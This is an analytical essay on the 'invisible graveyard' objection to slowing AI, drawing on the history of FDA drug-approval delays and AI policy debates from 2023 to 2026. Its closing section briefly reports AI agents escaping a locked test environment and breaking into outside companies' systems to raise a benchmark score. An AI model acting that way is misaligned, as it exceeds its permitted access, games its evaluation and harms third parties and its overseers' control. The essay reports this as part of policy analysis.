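# The invisible graveyard argument against precautionary AI regulation

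## The argument and its parts

The invisible graveyard argument is an objection to rules that slow the development of artificial intelligence. People who make it expect AI to save lives, mostly through medicine and science but also through greater wealth, and they conclude that a rule that delays AI kills people who would otherwise have been saved. The "invisible graveyard" refers to people who die because someone delayed or blocked a beneficial technology, and whose deaths nobody traces to the delay. Nobody can name these people, since their death certificates list causes such as cancer or heart failure, not a licensing requirement from years earlier.

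The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the argument its strongest form. It considers when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Bostrom rejects critics' common comparison of AI development to Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. He answers the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds it by arguing that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide about a dangerous operation. The patient may sensibly wait for a better surgeon, but each day of waiting carries its own risk, and a patient who holds out for a perfectly safe operation will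 die of the disease. So it may be worth accepting a considerable chance that launching advanced AI kills everyone. In many of Bostrom's models, though, the best course includes a short pause just before deployment.

The investor Marc Andreessen put the argument more bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023): "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He called it a form of murder when people die because an AI that would have saved them was blocked. He did not estimate how many lives would be lost or weigh them against any benefit of slowing AI. The argument applies to a current proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040, which Axios reported in *First look* (2026).

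### The phrase and its origin

The phrase "invisible graveyard" comes from the economist Alex Tabarrok's writing on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. In *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article for the Foundation for Economic Education, Tabarrok observed that newspapers write about the victims when the agency approves a bad drug. When it fails to approve a good drug, people die too, "but the bodies are buried in an invisible graveyard". A columnist in The Patriot Post (2018) later explained the phrase to general readers as a standard term, using the example of heart patients who had waited for beta blockers.

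The COVID-19 pandemic made the phrase more widely known. In *The Invisible Graveyard is Invisible No More*, a January 2021 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok recalled that only a few critics, mostly libertarians, had once been able to see these deaths. He also repeated a count he had publicised the month before, that 14,696 people in the United States had died of COVID since Pfizer asked the FDA to authorise its vaccine. That count includes everyone who died of COVID during the review, and the review itself must have caused fewer deaths, since few doses would have been ready on the first day and the vaccine could not have helped people already in intensive care. The difference is much larger between the 170,000 people who die each day and the number whom faster AI would have saved.

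### Seen and unseen costs, and two kinds of error

The phrase draws on the idea of opportunity cost, which is that the cost of a choice includes the best alternative given up by making it. The French economist Frédéric Bastiat, whom Andreessen lists among his "patron saints", gave the classic illustration in *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen* (1850). A boy breaks a window, and onlookers console his father by saying that glaziers must live. The glazier does earn six francs, but the father would otherwise have spent that money on shoes. Bastiat thought a good economist should also take into account the shoemaker's lost sale, which the onlookers do not see.

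By the same reasoning, a regulation can do what its drafters intended and still leave people worse off. Yun (2024), in *The Folly of AI Regulation*, makes this point about rules that fix a specific harm but dampen innovation, and Levine (2025), in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, applies it to the hundreds of AI bills before American states and cities. But Bastiat accepted that a policy could be worth its unseen costs. He had no objection to maintaining an army of a hundred thousand men if the nation needed them for its security, and objected only to people who counted the expense itself as a gain.

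A regulator can err by allowing something harmful, which critics of the FDA call a Type 1 error, or by blocking something good, a Type 2 error. *A Deadly Caution* and a longer essay, *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, give two reasons to expect too many Type 2 errors. The first is that their victims are harder to see. Parents whose child dies of a drug's side effects appear on television, while parents whose child dies for lack of an unapproved drug may never learn that it existed. The physician Henry Miller, who led the FDA team reviewing genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s, recalled that his team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but would not sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything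 went wrong. The second reason is that complaints, lawsuits and further study tend to correct the approval of a bad drug, whereas a good drug that never reaches patients generates no complaints.

The right amount of caution depends on the case. Tabarrok drew on a paper by Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo, who weighed the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one for different diseases. Under the usual standard, an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. They found that 27.9% would be better for pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone who has the advanced form. For prostate cancer they found 1.2%, which is stricter than current practice.

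Both reasons for suspecting over-caution weaken when the risk is human extinction. Extinction would leave nobody to complain, sue or run a further study, so a wrong approval would be the error that nobody could correct. The victims of a catastrophe that has not happened are also as invisible as the victims of delay, and a regulator would get no thanks for a rule that averted one. A regulator who responds only to visible victims might well be too lax about such a risk. The drug critics' argument applies better to the ordinary harms of AI, such as a faulty diagnosis, where the victim is visible and the developer can fix the fault.

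The rules in dispute are precautionary, meaning that they restrict a technology before anyone has shown harm, on the ground that the harm might be severe. Opponents such as Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute would let experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, a view summarised in the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI*. Precaution can stop short of prohibition. In *Regulating AI*, an interview for the American Enterprise Institute, Bronwyn Howell described it as release with guardrails, and pointed out that guardrails require some knowledge of the harm to guard against. With a medicine, for example, one knows at least that the people at risk are those who take it.

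### The chain of claims

Taken apart, the argument consists of four claims:

1. A given rule slows AI by some length of time.
2. The slowed AI would have produced benefits, which now arrive later or never.
3. Those benefits would have saved lives.
4. The delay does not reduce the catastrophe probability by enough to compensate for the lives lost.

All four parts of the argument have to hold. A reporting rule that delays no product causes no deaths through delay, however much AI might improve medicine. If clinical trials are what holds up new treatments, delaying AI by a year may delay those treatments by much less than a year. The FDA's critics can support the middle steps of their argument more easily, because a drug awaiting approval already exists and they can estimate the lives at stake from its trial results. Most of the cures that people expect from advanced AI do not exist yet, so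 they have no such results.

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year. (*How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) gives 63 million for 2025, based on United Nations figures.) Suppose that AI would eventually avert a share *s* of these deaths. Then a one-year delay results in 62 million × *s* additional deaths. This holds even if the benefits build up over decades, because the delay moves the whole build-up one year later, and the total loss equals one year of benefits at the final level.

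Against this stands the chance that the delay prevents extinction. Joseph Chamie, a former director of the United Nations Population Division, puts the world's population at 8.3 billion. Each percentage point off the catastrophe probability therefore saves 83 million lives in expectation, that is, on average over the possible outcomes. The delay breaks even when

*fall in catastrophe probability* = (62 million × *s* × *years of delay*) ÷ 8.3 billion,

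which comes to about 0.75 percentage points × *s* for each year. This is the break-even risk reduction. The table takes the numbers of deaths and of people as constant.

| Share of deaths AI would avert (*s*) | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Break-even risk reduction, one year | Break-even risk reduction, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62 million | 0.75 points | 7.5 points |
| Half | 31 million | 0.37 points | 3.7 points |
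| A tenth | 6.2 million | 0.075 points | 0.75 points |
| A hundredth | 620,000 | 0.0075 points | 0.075 points |

People on opposite sides of the policy dispute accept roughly this calculation. In the comments under Maxwell Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Matthew Barnett, who is averse to strong controls on AI, took the yearly death rate of 0.7% as the threshold that a one-year pause must beat. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has since co-written the proposal to wait until 2040, agreed that this was the right threshold for anyone mainly concerned with people now alive. They disagreed almost entirely about the last step of the argument, whether a pause would beat that threshold, and neither had a measurement. Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause around the time AI reaches general human ability would improve the odds by ten percentage points or more. Barnett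 put the total probability of catastrophe at not much above 10%, which leaves little room for a gain of that size. He found it plausible that a pause could beat the threshold but doubted the explanations he had heard of how it would make AI safer.

The calculation needs one correction, which matters most to pessimists. Someone who dies during the delay has lost only a *chance* of rescue, because the earlier launch might have killed that person along with everyone else. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the bar falls by roughly the factor (1 − *p*). It is about 0.67 points × *s* per year at 10%, and about 0.37 at 50%. As *p* approaches 1, the expected loss from delay approaches zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, put *p* close to 1. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they call "now or never" a false dichotomy, since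 the benefits will still be there for a civilisation that takes the time to do the job properly. People who die in the meantime would miss those benefits, but if a rushed launch yields only death, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, it would not have saved them either.

Counting lives also ignores how many years each person could gain. Most people who die in a given year are old or ill, while extinction would kill everyone, and Bostrom rounds the average remaining lifespan to 40 years. If preventing a death gave that person ten more years, counting life-years would lower the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a delay to a quarter of its previous level. But if AI could reverse ageing, an eighty-year-old who died during the delay would lose as many centuries of life as a child, and the required reduction would return to that level. Bostrom builds his own models on this second possibility.

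The argument also leaves future generations out of its calculation. It takes the person-affecting view, on which a choice is judged only by its effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we do. On the impersonal view, possible future people count too, so extinction would also mean the loss of all the lives that would have followed, and a tiny reduction in risk could justify a long delay. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues, however, that a strictly utilitarian case for delay needs a further premise, such as that the AIs themselves would have no morally valuable consciousness.

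The inputs are also unknown. Estimates of *s* depend on what an AI that nobody has built could do for medicine, and a delay might even increase risk. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, in which case no value of *s* would justify it.

### Three arguments that often accompany it

Opponents of AI regulation seldom rely only on the deaths caused by delay. Andreessen also warns in his manifesto that technologically weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals, and in current debate the rival is usually China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) criticises this reasoning as "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that dismantling safety oversight lets a country dominate AI and so makes it secure. The rivalry argument would still apply if AI never cured anybody, because it concerns who holds the technology. An enforceable treaty that slowed every country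 equally would remove the fear of losing the race, but it would increase the deaths caused by delay.

Others object that rules protect incumbents. The newsletter Faster, Please!, in *The negative feedback loop that could "doom" AI*, relays the legal scholar Eric Goldman's prediction that compliance costs will leave generative AI to a few large companies. This objection is to the design of rules, and an exemption for small firms might meet it. The exemption would not prevent deaths from delay if the life-saving work was being done by large firms. Maxwell Tabarrok combines the objection about incumbents with the graveyard argument. He predicts that governments will regulate AI badly because they favour small, well-organised groups. His other reason, and the only one that bears on the graveyard argument, is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting more harshly than equal harm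 done by failing to act.

Finally, some hold that the danger from AI is imaginary. Andreessen counts "existential risk" among the "zombie ideas" of a campaign against technology and calls the fears unwarranted. If he is right, delay reduces no risk, and nothing offsets any deaths it causes. Bostrom, by contrast, grants that launching superintelligence could kill everyone, but argues that it may still be the better bet for people now alive.

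## Drug approval: the case the argument is modelled on

The complaint that drug regulators kill through delay grew out of a law the US Congress passed in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 account of the dispute by the political scientist David Seidman, describes the earlier rules. From 1938 a manufacturer had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it after sixty days unless the agency objected. The FDA could not demand proof that the drug worked, and practically nobody supervised its testing on patients.

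Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept it off the US market because she considered the testing inadequate. But about 20,000 American patients still received it as an "experimental" drug, and ten of their babies were born deformed.

The 1962 Kefauver-Harris amendments required manufacturers to get the FDA's permission before testing a drug on people, to show through well-controlled trials that it worked, and to wait for the agency's express approval. Parke-Davis had sent the FDA a 27-page report when it launched an epinephrine preparation in 1938, but its 1968 application for the anaesthetic ketamine ran to 72,000 pages. *Deadly Overcaution*, an essay from around 1990 by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, puts the average review at seven months in 1962 and thirty in 1967.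 It presents the law as ironic, because thalidomide was unsafe rather than ineffective and the old rules had already blocked its sale. But those rules had not protected the 20,000 patients in the loose experiments, and the new controls on human testing addressed that failure.

### Peltzman's estimate

The economists Daniel Klein and Alex Tabarrok explain in *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* that a testing requirement can cause deaths in two ways. People die waiting for a good drug to be approved, and the expense of testing stops companies from developing other drugs. Sam Peltzman, a Chicago school economist, published the first serious cost-benefit study of the 1962 law in 1973, and most of it concerns the drugs that never appeared.

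Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to model how the number of new drugs responded to growing demand, then used the model to predict the number after 1962. *Peltzman Revisited*, a re-examination by the economist Casey Mulligan (2021), reports his estimate that the law had cut new chemical entities (drugs with a new active molecule) from 41 a year to 16.

Congress had wanted to stop the useless ones among these drugs, so Peltzman had to estimate how much Americans had been wasting on them. He reasoned that if exaggerated claims were fooling doctors, they would prescribe less of a drug once they had experience of it. He therefore used prices and market shares to compare demand for new drugs shortly after launch with demand four years later. Demand had hardly fallen, so he concluded that the law had little waste to prevent. He estimated that it saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective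 drugs, but cost them $300–400 million a year by reducing the flow of new drugs and of information about them, and about $50 million a year by weakening competition. The net loss to consumers was comparable to a tax of 5 to 10% on their drug purchases.

The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, and that the number of important new drugs had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman's model already allowed for the earlier trend, and he objected that the FDA's judgment of which drugs were important was highly subjective. The policy analyst Dale Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, added that drug introductions had fallen in other countries too, and that thalidomide may have made companies more careful even without a new law. Still, American introductions fell by 54% relative to British ones, which a worldwide decline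 cannot explain. A later study by Steven Wiggins, using only data from the 1970s, found that regulation had reduced new drug introductions by 60%.

Peltzman's low figure for waste is more doubtful, since it assumes that doctors discover within four years whether a drug works. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, cited a drug that doctors often prescribed although most experts thought they should hardly use it. If that is common, demand for useless drugs stays high and Peltzman's comparison cannot detect the waste. Gieringer made a similar point about patent medicines, which had earned fortunes although they cured nothing. Peltzman also used expert judgement as a check, but the results were mixed. Drugs that the American Medical Association considered ineffective were more common before 1963, yet they took a somewhat larger share of sales afterwards.

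### The drug lag and the beta-blockers

Peltzman expressed his result in money. The pharmacologist William Wardell, in *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies?* (1979), tried to show that delay had also led to deaths. He compared the United States with Britain, where medical standards were similar, and found that useful drugs were reaching American patients later than patients elsewhere, which critics called a drug lag. In nine fields of medicine, the number of drugs introduced since 1962 that were available only in Britain was three to four times the number available only in the United States. Of the drugs available in both countries, about twice as many had reached British patients first as had reached American patients first. Between 1963 and 1973 the FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure.

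More drugs do not necessarily mean better treatment, so Wardell had also reviewed the medical evidence on most of them and surveyed doctors in both countries. British doctors considered the missing drugs important, while American doctors were mostly unaware of them. Wardell's findings persuaded people whom Peltzman's economics had not. Seidman reports that in 1974 the head of the FDA's drug bureau retracted the agency's earlier denials of a lag.

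The best-known death toll concerns beta-blockers, which slow the heart and can prevent a second heart attack. Donald Kennedy, an FDA commissioner in the 1970s, defended the agency's delay in approving several of them by arguing that they might cause tumours and needed long-term animal studies first. Wardell answered that one of them, practolol, would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it optimally. He showed no calculation for this figure. *Improvement in prognosis of myocardial infarction by long-term beta-adrenoreceptor blockade using practolol* (1975) describes a trial in 3,038 patients recovering from heart attacks, which the investigators had to stop early because practolol was causing serious reactions in the eyes, skin and abdominal lining. Gieringer lists about 1,000 claims of injury from the drug in Britain. Wardell knew of the toxicity but judged it small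 and controllable in patients at such high risk of dying.

The estimate for another beta-blocker, timolol, is firmer. A trial published in 1981 showed that it reduced deaths after a heart attack, and the FDA itself estimated that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 Americans a year. The agency approved this use seven months after the trial appeared. Gieringer multiplied the yearly figure by seven months to get roughly 4,000 to 5,800 preventable deaths. He then noted that Wardell had seen clinical evidence for beta-blockers as early as 1974. Multiplying by seven years instead gave him 45,000 to 70,000 deaths.

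The seven-month figure rests on a completed trial. The seven-year figure also depends on the assumptions that the evidence available in 1974 was good enough to act on and that doctors would have immediately given the drug to nearly everyone who could benefit. Propranolol, another beta-blocker, had been on sale in the United States since 1968, and doctors could legally prescribe it for uses the FDA had not approved, though they were often reluctant to. Popular versions of the story leave out propranolol. For example, Econlib, an online economics library, states that beta-blockers reached Europe in 1967 and the United States only in 1976.

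Gieringer also estimated how many deaths result from delaying new drugs in general. From death statistics and conversations with medical experts, he judged that new drugs had lowered American mortality by 50 to 102 deaths per 100,000 people between 1950 and 1977, or about two to four a year. If every new drug had come a year later, mortality would have been two to four deaths per 100,000 higher each year. In a population of 200 million, that is 37,000 to 76,000 extra deaths per decade. He also listed three drug disasters in thirty years that might each have harmed as many as 10,000 Americans. Even allowing for large errors, the deaths from delay look larger. Counting years of life would narrow the gap, because thalidomide's victims were newborns and the drugs mostly prevented strokes.

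His method assumes that approving a drug earlier would bring all of its benefits forward by the same amount of time, and he gave a reason to doubt this. Drugs for high blood pressure, which account for much of the total, were underused for over a decade after approval, until a public education campaign in the 1970s persuaded people to take them. Earlier approval would not necessarily have led to an earlier campaign.

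### Blame for approval and blame for delay

Critics say the lag exists because officials face much more blame for approving a drug than for failing to approve one. The best evidence for this comes from Alexander Schmidt, FDA commissioner in the mid-1970s. He could find no congressional hearing that had investigated the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings attacking approvals had been too frequent to count. Wardell gives the example of propranolol, which the FDA approved for angina in 1974 based on thirteen published studies. A House subcommittee then accused the agency of breaking the law by approving the drug on inadequate evidence.

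The FDA also faces pressure to approve drugs. Seidman quotes the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who told the Senate that industry pressure on the agency was a thousand times greater than pressure from consumer groups. Patients can also push for approval when they know what they are missing. Congressmen with Parkinson's disease urged the FDA to release L-Dopa early in 1970, and after AIDS activists organised in the 1980s the agency allowed wider use of experimental drugs. Part of the heart-drug delay also came from one official. FDA staff told Seidman that this official, who had the power to block heart drugs, had distrusted everything companies told him, and Wardell observed that approvals improved once the agency changed its management. If the delay came from an incentive that acts on every official, it should not have depended so much on who held the job.

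A 1992 law has since weakened the charge by letting the FDA collect fees from drug companies in return for meeting review targets. Tomas Philipson and colleagues, whom Mulligan cites, found that the law benefited consumers considerably and reduced safety only minimally.

### Covid tests and vaccines

The Covid pandemic revived the argument because the disease was already killing people in known numbers while tests and vaccines awaited approval. Commercial and university laboratories had tests by February 2020, but FDA procedures kept the tests off the market. Moderna made its first batch of vaccine for clinical trials that month and received authorisation in December, after the trials.

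Mulligan calculated what a six-month delay of a vaccine would cost the United States. Without a vaccine, about 250,000 people would die of Covid in that time, and a vaccine 90% effective against death would save 225,000 of them. He valued each death at $2.1 million, about a fifth of the usual American figure, because the people who died of Covid had fewer healthy years ahead of them than the average person. At that value, the preventable deaths cost $0.47 trillion. A second method, which also counts the work, schooling and ordinary life that people gave up to avoid infection, gives between $0.7 and $2 trillion, most of it from lost activity. The six months is illustrative, not an estimate of how long the FDA actually held up the vaccines.

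His main addition to Peltzman is that people turn to substitutes while they wait, and no regulator tests those substitutes. During the pandemic schools closed, a fifth of adults skipped or postponed medical care for serious problems, and shops could sell a thermometer to detect a Covid fever but not a more accurate unapproved test. A rule that keeps an untested vaccine off the market may therefore increase the total use of untested measures. In a blog post also titled *Peltzman Revisited*, Tabarrok accepts that delay does less harm where the substitutes work, and thinks the FDA is right to give priority to drugs with few alternatives.

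School closures are a weaker example than Mulligan suggests. Most American schools closed on 16 March 2020, the day Moderna first injected a volunteer with its vaccine, so no approval rule could have kept them open. The vaccine's timing matters only for later closures, in districts that would not reopen until teachers were vaccinated.

Mulligan also looked at generic drugs, where the FDA has already certified the original product, so caution adds little protection. Monthly approvals rose from 54 to 73 after the agency began to favour competition in 2017. He estimated the gain from easier entry between 2012 and 2020 at somewhat over 1% of what drugs earn before their patents expire, after subtracting the loss from weaker incentives to invent. Peltzman had estimated the net loss from the 1962 law at about 8% of industry revenue.

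### How much proof to demand

There is also a case for requiring trials. Without outside checks, patients depend on doctors, who depend on manufacturers for information. Seidman notes that drug companies made broader claims and disclosed fewer hazards in Latin America, where regulation was looser, than in the United States. The FDA put the arthritis drug Oraflex on a fast track in 1982, relying partly on foreign data, and the drug killed 11 Americans before its withdrawal. James Jondrow, in a 1972 thesis that Gieringer discusses, found that the benefits of the efficacy rule exceeded the expense of the tests, though he left out the harm from delay. Wardell, unlike Peltzman, wanted to keep the rule. He proposed releasing most drugs after the middle stage of trials and replacing the last stage with close monitoring of patients.

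Tabarrok's evidence that the right standard of proof varies by disease came from *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015). Montazerhodjat and Lo supposed that a new drug has an even chance of working, and chose the trial that minimises

*expected harm* = ½ (*N c₁ α* + *n c₁*) + ½ (*N c₂ β* + *n γ N c₂*).

Here *N* is the number of people with the disease and *n* is the number in each half of the trial. *α* is the chance of approving a useless drug, and *β* is the chance of rejecting a good one. The harm per patient is *c₁* when a useless drug has side effects and *c₂* when a patient misses a good drug. The last term covers delay, since each extra volunteer makes everyone else wait slightly longer (*γ* is 0.00004). The paper uses national disease statistics to set *c₁* at 0.07 for every drug, on a scale where death is 1, and to calculate *c₂* from the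 deaths and disability that each disease causes.

| Disease | Harm of missing a good drug (*c₂*) | Patients in each half of the trial | Best chance of approving a useless drug (*α*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |
| *Conventional trial with a 90% chance of detecting a good drug* | – | 1,345 | 2.5% |

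The usual 2.5% standard was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases in the analysis and too lax for five, including diabetes and breast cancer. In the published version, which has the same title, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) gave ranges for the best standard of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. The results do not support simply testing less, because the best trial was larger than the conventional one in the table for 22 of the 25 diseases. This is because a larger trial rarely misses a good drug. The FDA has not adopted this way of setting the standard. According to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, the agency's new guidance still begins with calibrating trials to the rate of false approvals.

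The formula implies that a regulator should approve the drug if the trial result is more than *c₁/c₂* times as likely with a working drug as with a useless one. For pancreatic cancer the ratio is about a tenth, so a regulator should approve even when the evidence suggests the drug doesn't work. For prostate cancer the ratio is 1.4.

### Where the analogy to AI holds and fails

The analogy holds well for AI products that resemble drugs. A program that reads X-rays exists before a regulator considers it, researchers can count the tumours it finds in a trial, and a hospital can switch it off if it proves unreliable. An official who licensed it would face the same lopsided blame as an FDA reviewer, and patients without it would use whatever substitutes they had.

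The possible harm is much larger with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A drug harms the people who take it and sometimes their children, and even thalidomide's victims numbered in the tens of thousands at most. Suppose that launching an AI might kill everyone, and that waiting a year would reveal whether it would. On the scale above, a wrong launch is a loss of 1 for every person alive, while a year's wait is a loss of at most 0.0075, the share of humanity that dies in a year. If the AI were initially judged equally likely to be safe or lethal, launching now would be justified only by evidence about 133 times as likely to appear if it were safe as if it were lethal. But if refusal meant never launching, the loss from refusing would also approach 1 for people now alive, since all would eventually die of something that AI might have prevented. The drug model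 treats a rejection as final, whereas most proposals to slow AI would postpone the launch.

Drug disasters also end, because someone notices the victims and withdraws the drug. Testing alone does not ensure that the harm is found. Thirteen of 22 later animal experiments failed to reveal thalidomide's effects, and Gieringer doubted that more laboratory work in 1961 would have exposed them. He thought the United States had escaped largely because other countries used the drug first, and that Americans might have suffered the disaster themselves if every country had been as cautious as theirs. A limited AI accident could serve as a similar warning, and a policy that prevented all small accidents might leave people less prepared for large ones. But extinction would leave no one to learn from it, and people can withdraw an AI system only while they are still able to shut it down.

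The benefits of future AI are also harder to measure than timolol's were. Treatments that it might discover are more like the 25 drugs a year that Peltzman thought the 1962 law had prevented. Mulligan concedes that nobody can easily say which diseases those drugs would have treated or how well, though Peltzman could at least use the sales of earlier drugs as a guide.

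## How the argument has been used in AI policy disputes since 2023

Most people who brought the argument into AI politics simply asserted that slower AI progress would lead to more deaths. Many of their allies preferred other objections to regulation, such as competition from China or the motives of AI companies. By 2026, some people who expected the largest medical gains from AI were themselves asking for slower progress.

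### The pause letter and Andreessen's manifesto

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. No leading laboratory did so. A week later the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) published *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), which described the letter as a call to freeze both research and deployment. That overstates the request. A hospital could have kept using GPT-4 during the pause, so the only medical benefits at stake were those that needed a stronger model. AEI also attacked the fear behind the letter, citing a separate proposal to enforce limits on AI with airstrikes, even at the risk of nuclear war. It concluded that people most needed a pause on dystopian thinking.

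If AI would eventually avert a tenth of all deaths, a six-month delay would result in about 3 million additional deaths. To save as many lives in expectation, the delay would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by about 0.04 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but in 2023 it was hard to explain how a pause would lower the probability at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that a pause had made little sense at the time because nobody could have used the extra months well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared research on their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

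The Future of Life Institute had also wanted time to build regulatory institutions. Koopman and Frazier, of the pro-technology Abundance Institute, answered in 2026 that people cannot design institutions for a technology they have frozen, because they learn to understand it only by building and using it. They added that the predicted catastrophes had not happened and that deployment had improved safety. But the fact that earlier models were harmless is weak evidence about much stronger ones, and a few months later OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems.

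Marc Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on 16 October 2023. Jones (2023), in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*, counted 113 uses of the phrase "We believe". One of the beliefs Andreessen stated is that any deceleration of AI will cost lives. He supported it by saying that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, but he did not identify a rule that was slowing AI down. The only mention of regulation Jones found was "regulatory capture" (companies bending regulation to their own advantage), which Andreessen included in a list of enemies.

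404 Media reported in its headline that Andreessen had called AI regulation a form of murder. He had written "deceleration", a broader term that also covers a company choosing to slow down. 404 Media traced his language to effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", an online movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible and calls its opponents "decels". Andreessen linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders.

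The manifesto got a poor reception in the press. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) complained that Andreessen had gone too far near the end of the piece, and quoted his claim that AI can save lives "if we let it" as an example of his faith in technology. A commentary in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. The question is fair, but it doesn't refute his claim, because the pause letter concerned general-purpose models, which medical researchers also use. A pause on frontier AI would cause few deaths if the cures will come from specialised programs that nobody proposes to restrict, but if they will come from the frontier models themselves, it would slow medicine whether or not anyone intends it.

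### State laws and the federal moratorium

In 2024 the main American dispute was over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill's opponents mostly spoke of lost innovation. *Innovation Can't Win*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, is typical. It warns that red tape would stifle the benefits of AI, but doesn't specify which benefits people would lose or how many people would lose them.

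The state AI bills of 2025 often addressed "algorithmic discrimination" (unfair treatment of people by automated decisions). The R Street Institute's *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation* opposed them. In an essay for Newsday, the law scholar Kevin Frazier illustrated the objection with a hypothetical St. Louis startup that, in 2028, has a model that detects pancreatic cancer six months earlier than the best radiologists. A state law from 2025 requires an outside bias audit every year, and there are too few auditors. The startup runs out of money, its founders leave for Singapore, and thousands of Americans go without a tool that would have saved their lives.

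Frazier says the story is fiction, and it depends on several things going wrong in turn. If the founders rebuild in Singapore, the model still reaches patients somewhere, and Americans get it late, as Wardell described with drugs, rather than never. Legislators could also exempt medical software, which the FDA already reviews. But Frazier has an easier case to make than Andreessen had, because a bias audit does nothing to prevent extinction. He has to show that the lives lost outweigh the unfair decisions the audit would have caught, not that they exceed the lives saved from a catastrophe.

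Brian Williamson, a technology policy consultant, made a similar argument for the Center for European Policy Analysis and supported it with figures. He cited a study in which delaying breast cancer surgery by eight weeks raised the risk of death by 17%, and by twelve weeks, 26%. He concluded that special rules for AI would lead to deaths by delaying safety improvements. The figures are for women with a diagnosed tumour awaiting an established operation. They would apply to an AI rule only if AI shortened that wait by weeks and the rule kept hospitals from using it.

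In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a clause in a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, ruling out laws like the one in Frazier's story. Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, mocked AI "evangelists" for promising to cure intractable diseases while ignoring the water and energy that AI consumes. Amodei also opposed the clause, although he expected AI to bring great medical benefits. *Anthropic's CEO wrote an op-ed against the proposed 10-year moratorium* quotes him calling it "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology advancing so fast. He wanted a federal transparency standard instead. Supporting such a standard is consistent with expecting great cures, since publishing information about a model need not delay it much. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

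### The letter of July 2026

The dispute changed in the summer of 2026, when AI companies reported alarming behaviour by their own models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that in June Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call for a globally coordinated way of pausing AI, and that on 21 July OpenAI revealed its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

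A week later, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies released a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so the graveyard argument applies only to a slowdown that the tools might later make possible.

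The signers presented extra time as a way to obtain the benefits of AI. In a sentence that the blogger Manton Reece (2026) reposted, they wrote that "to realize AI's potential" society might need the option to buy time for security measures and stronger oversight. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes one of them, the policy writer Dean Ball, saying that the slowdown he had in mind would be temporary and would leave progress much faster than it was in the summer of 2026.

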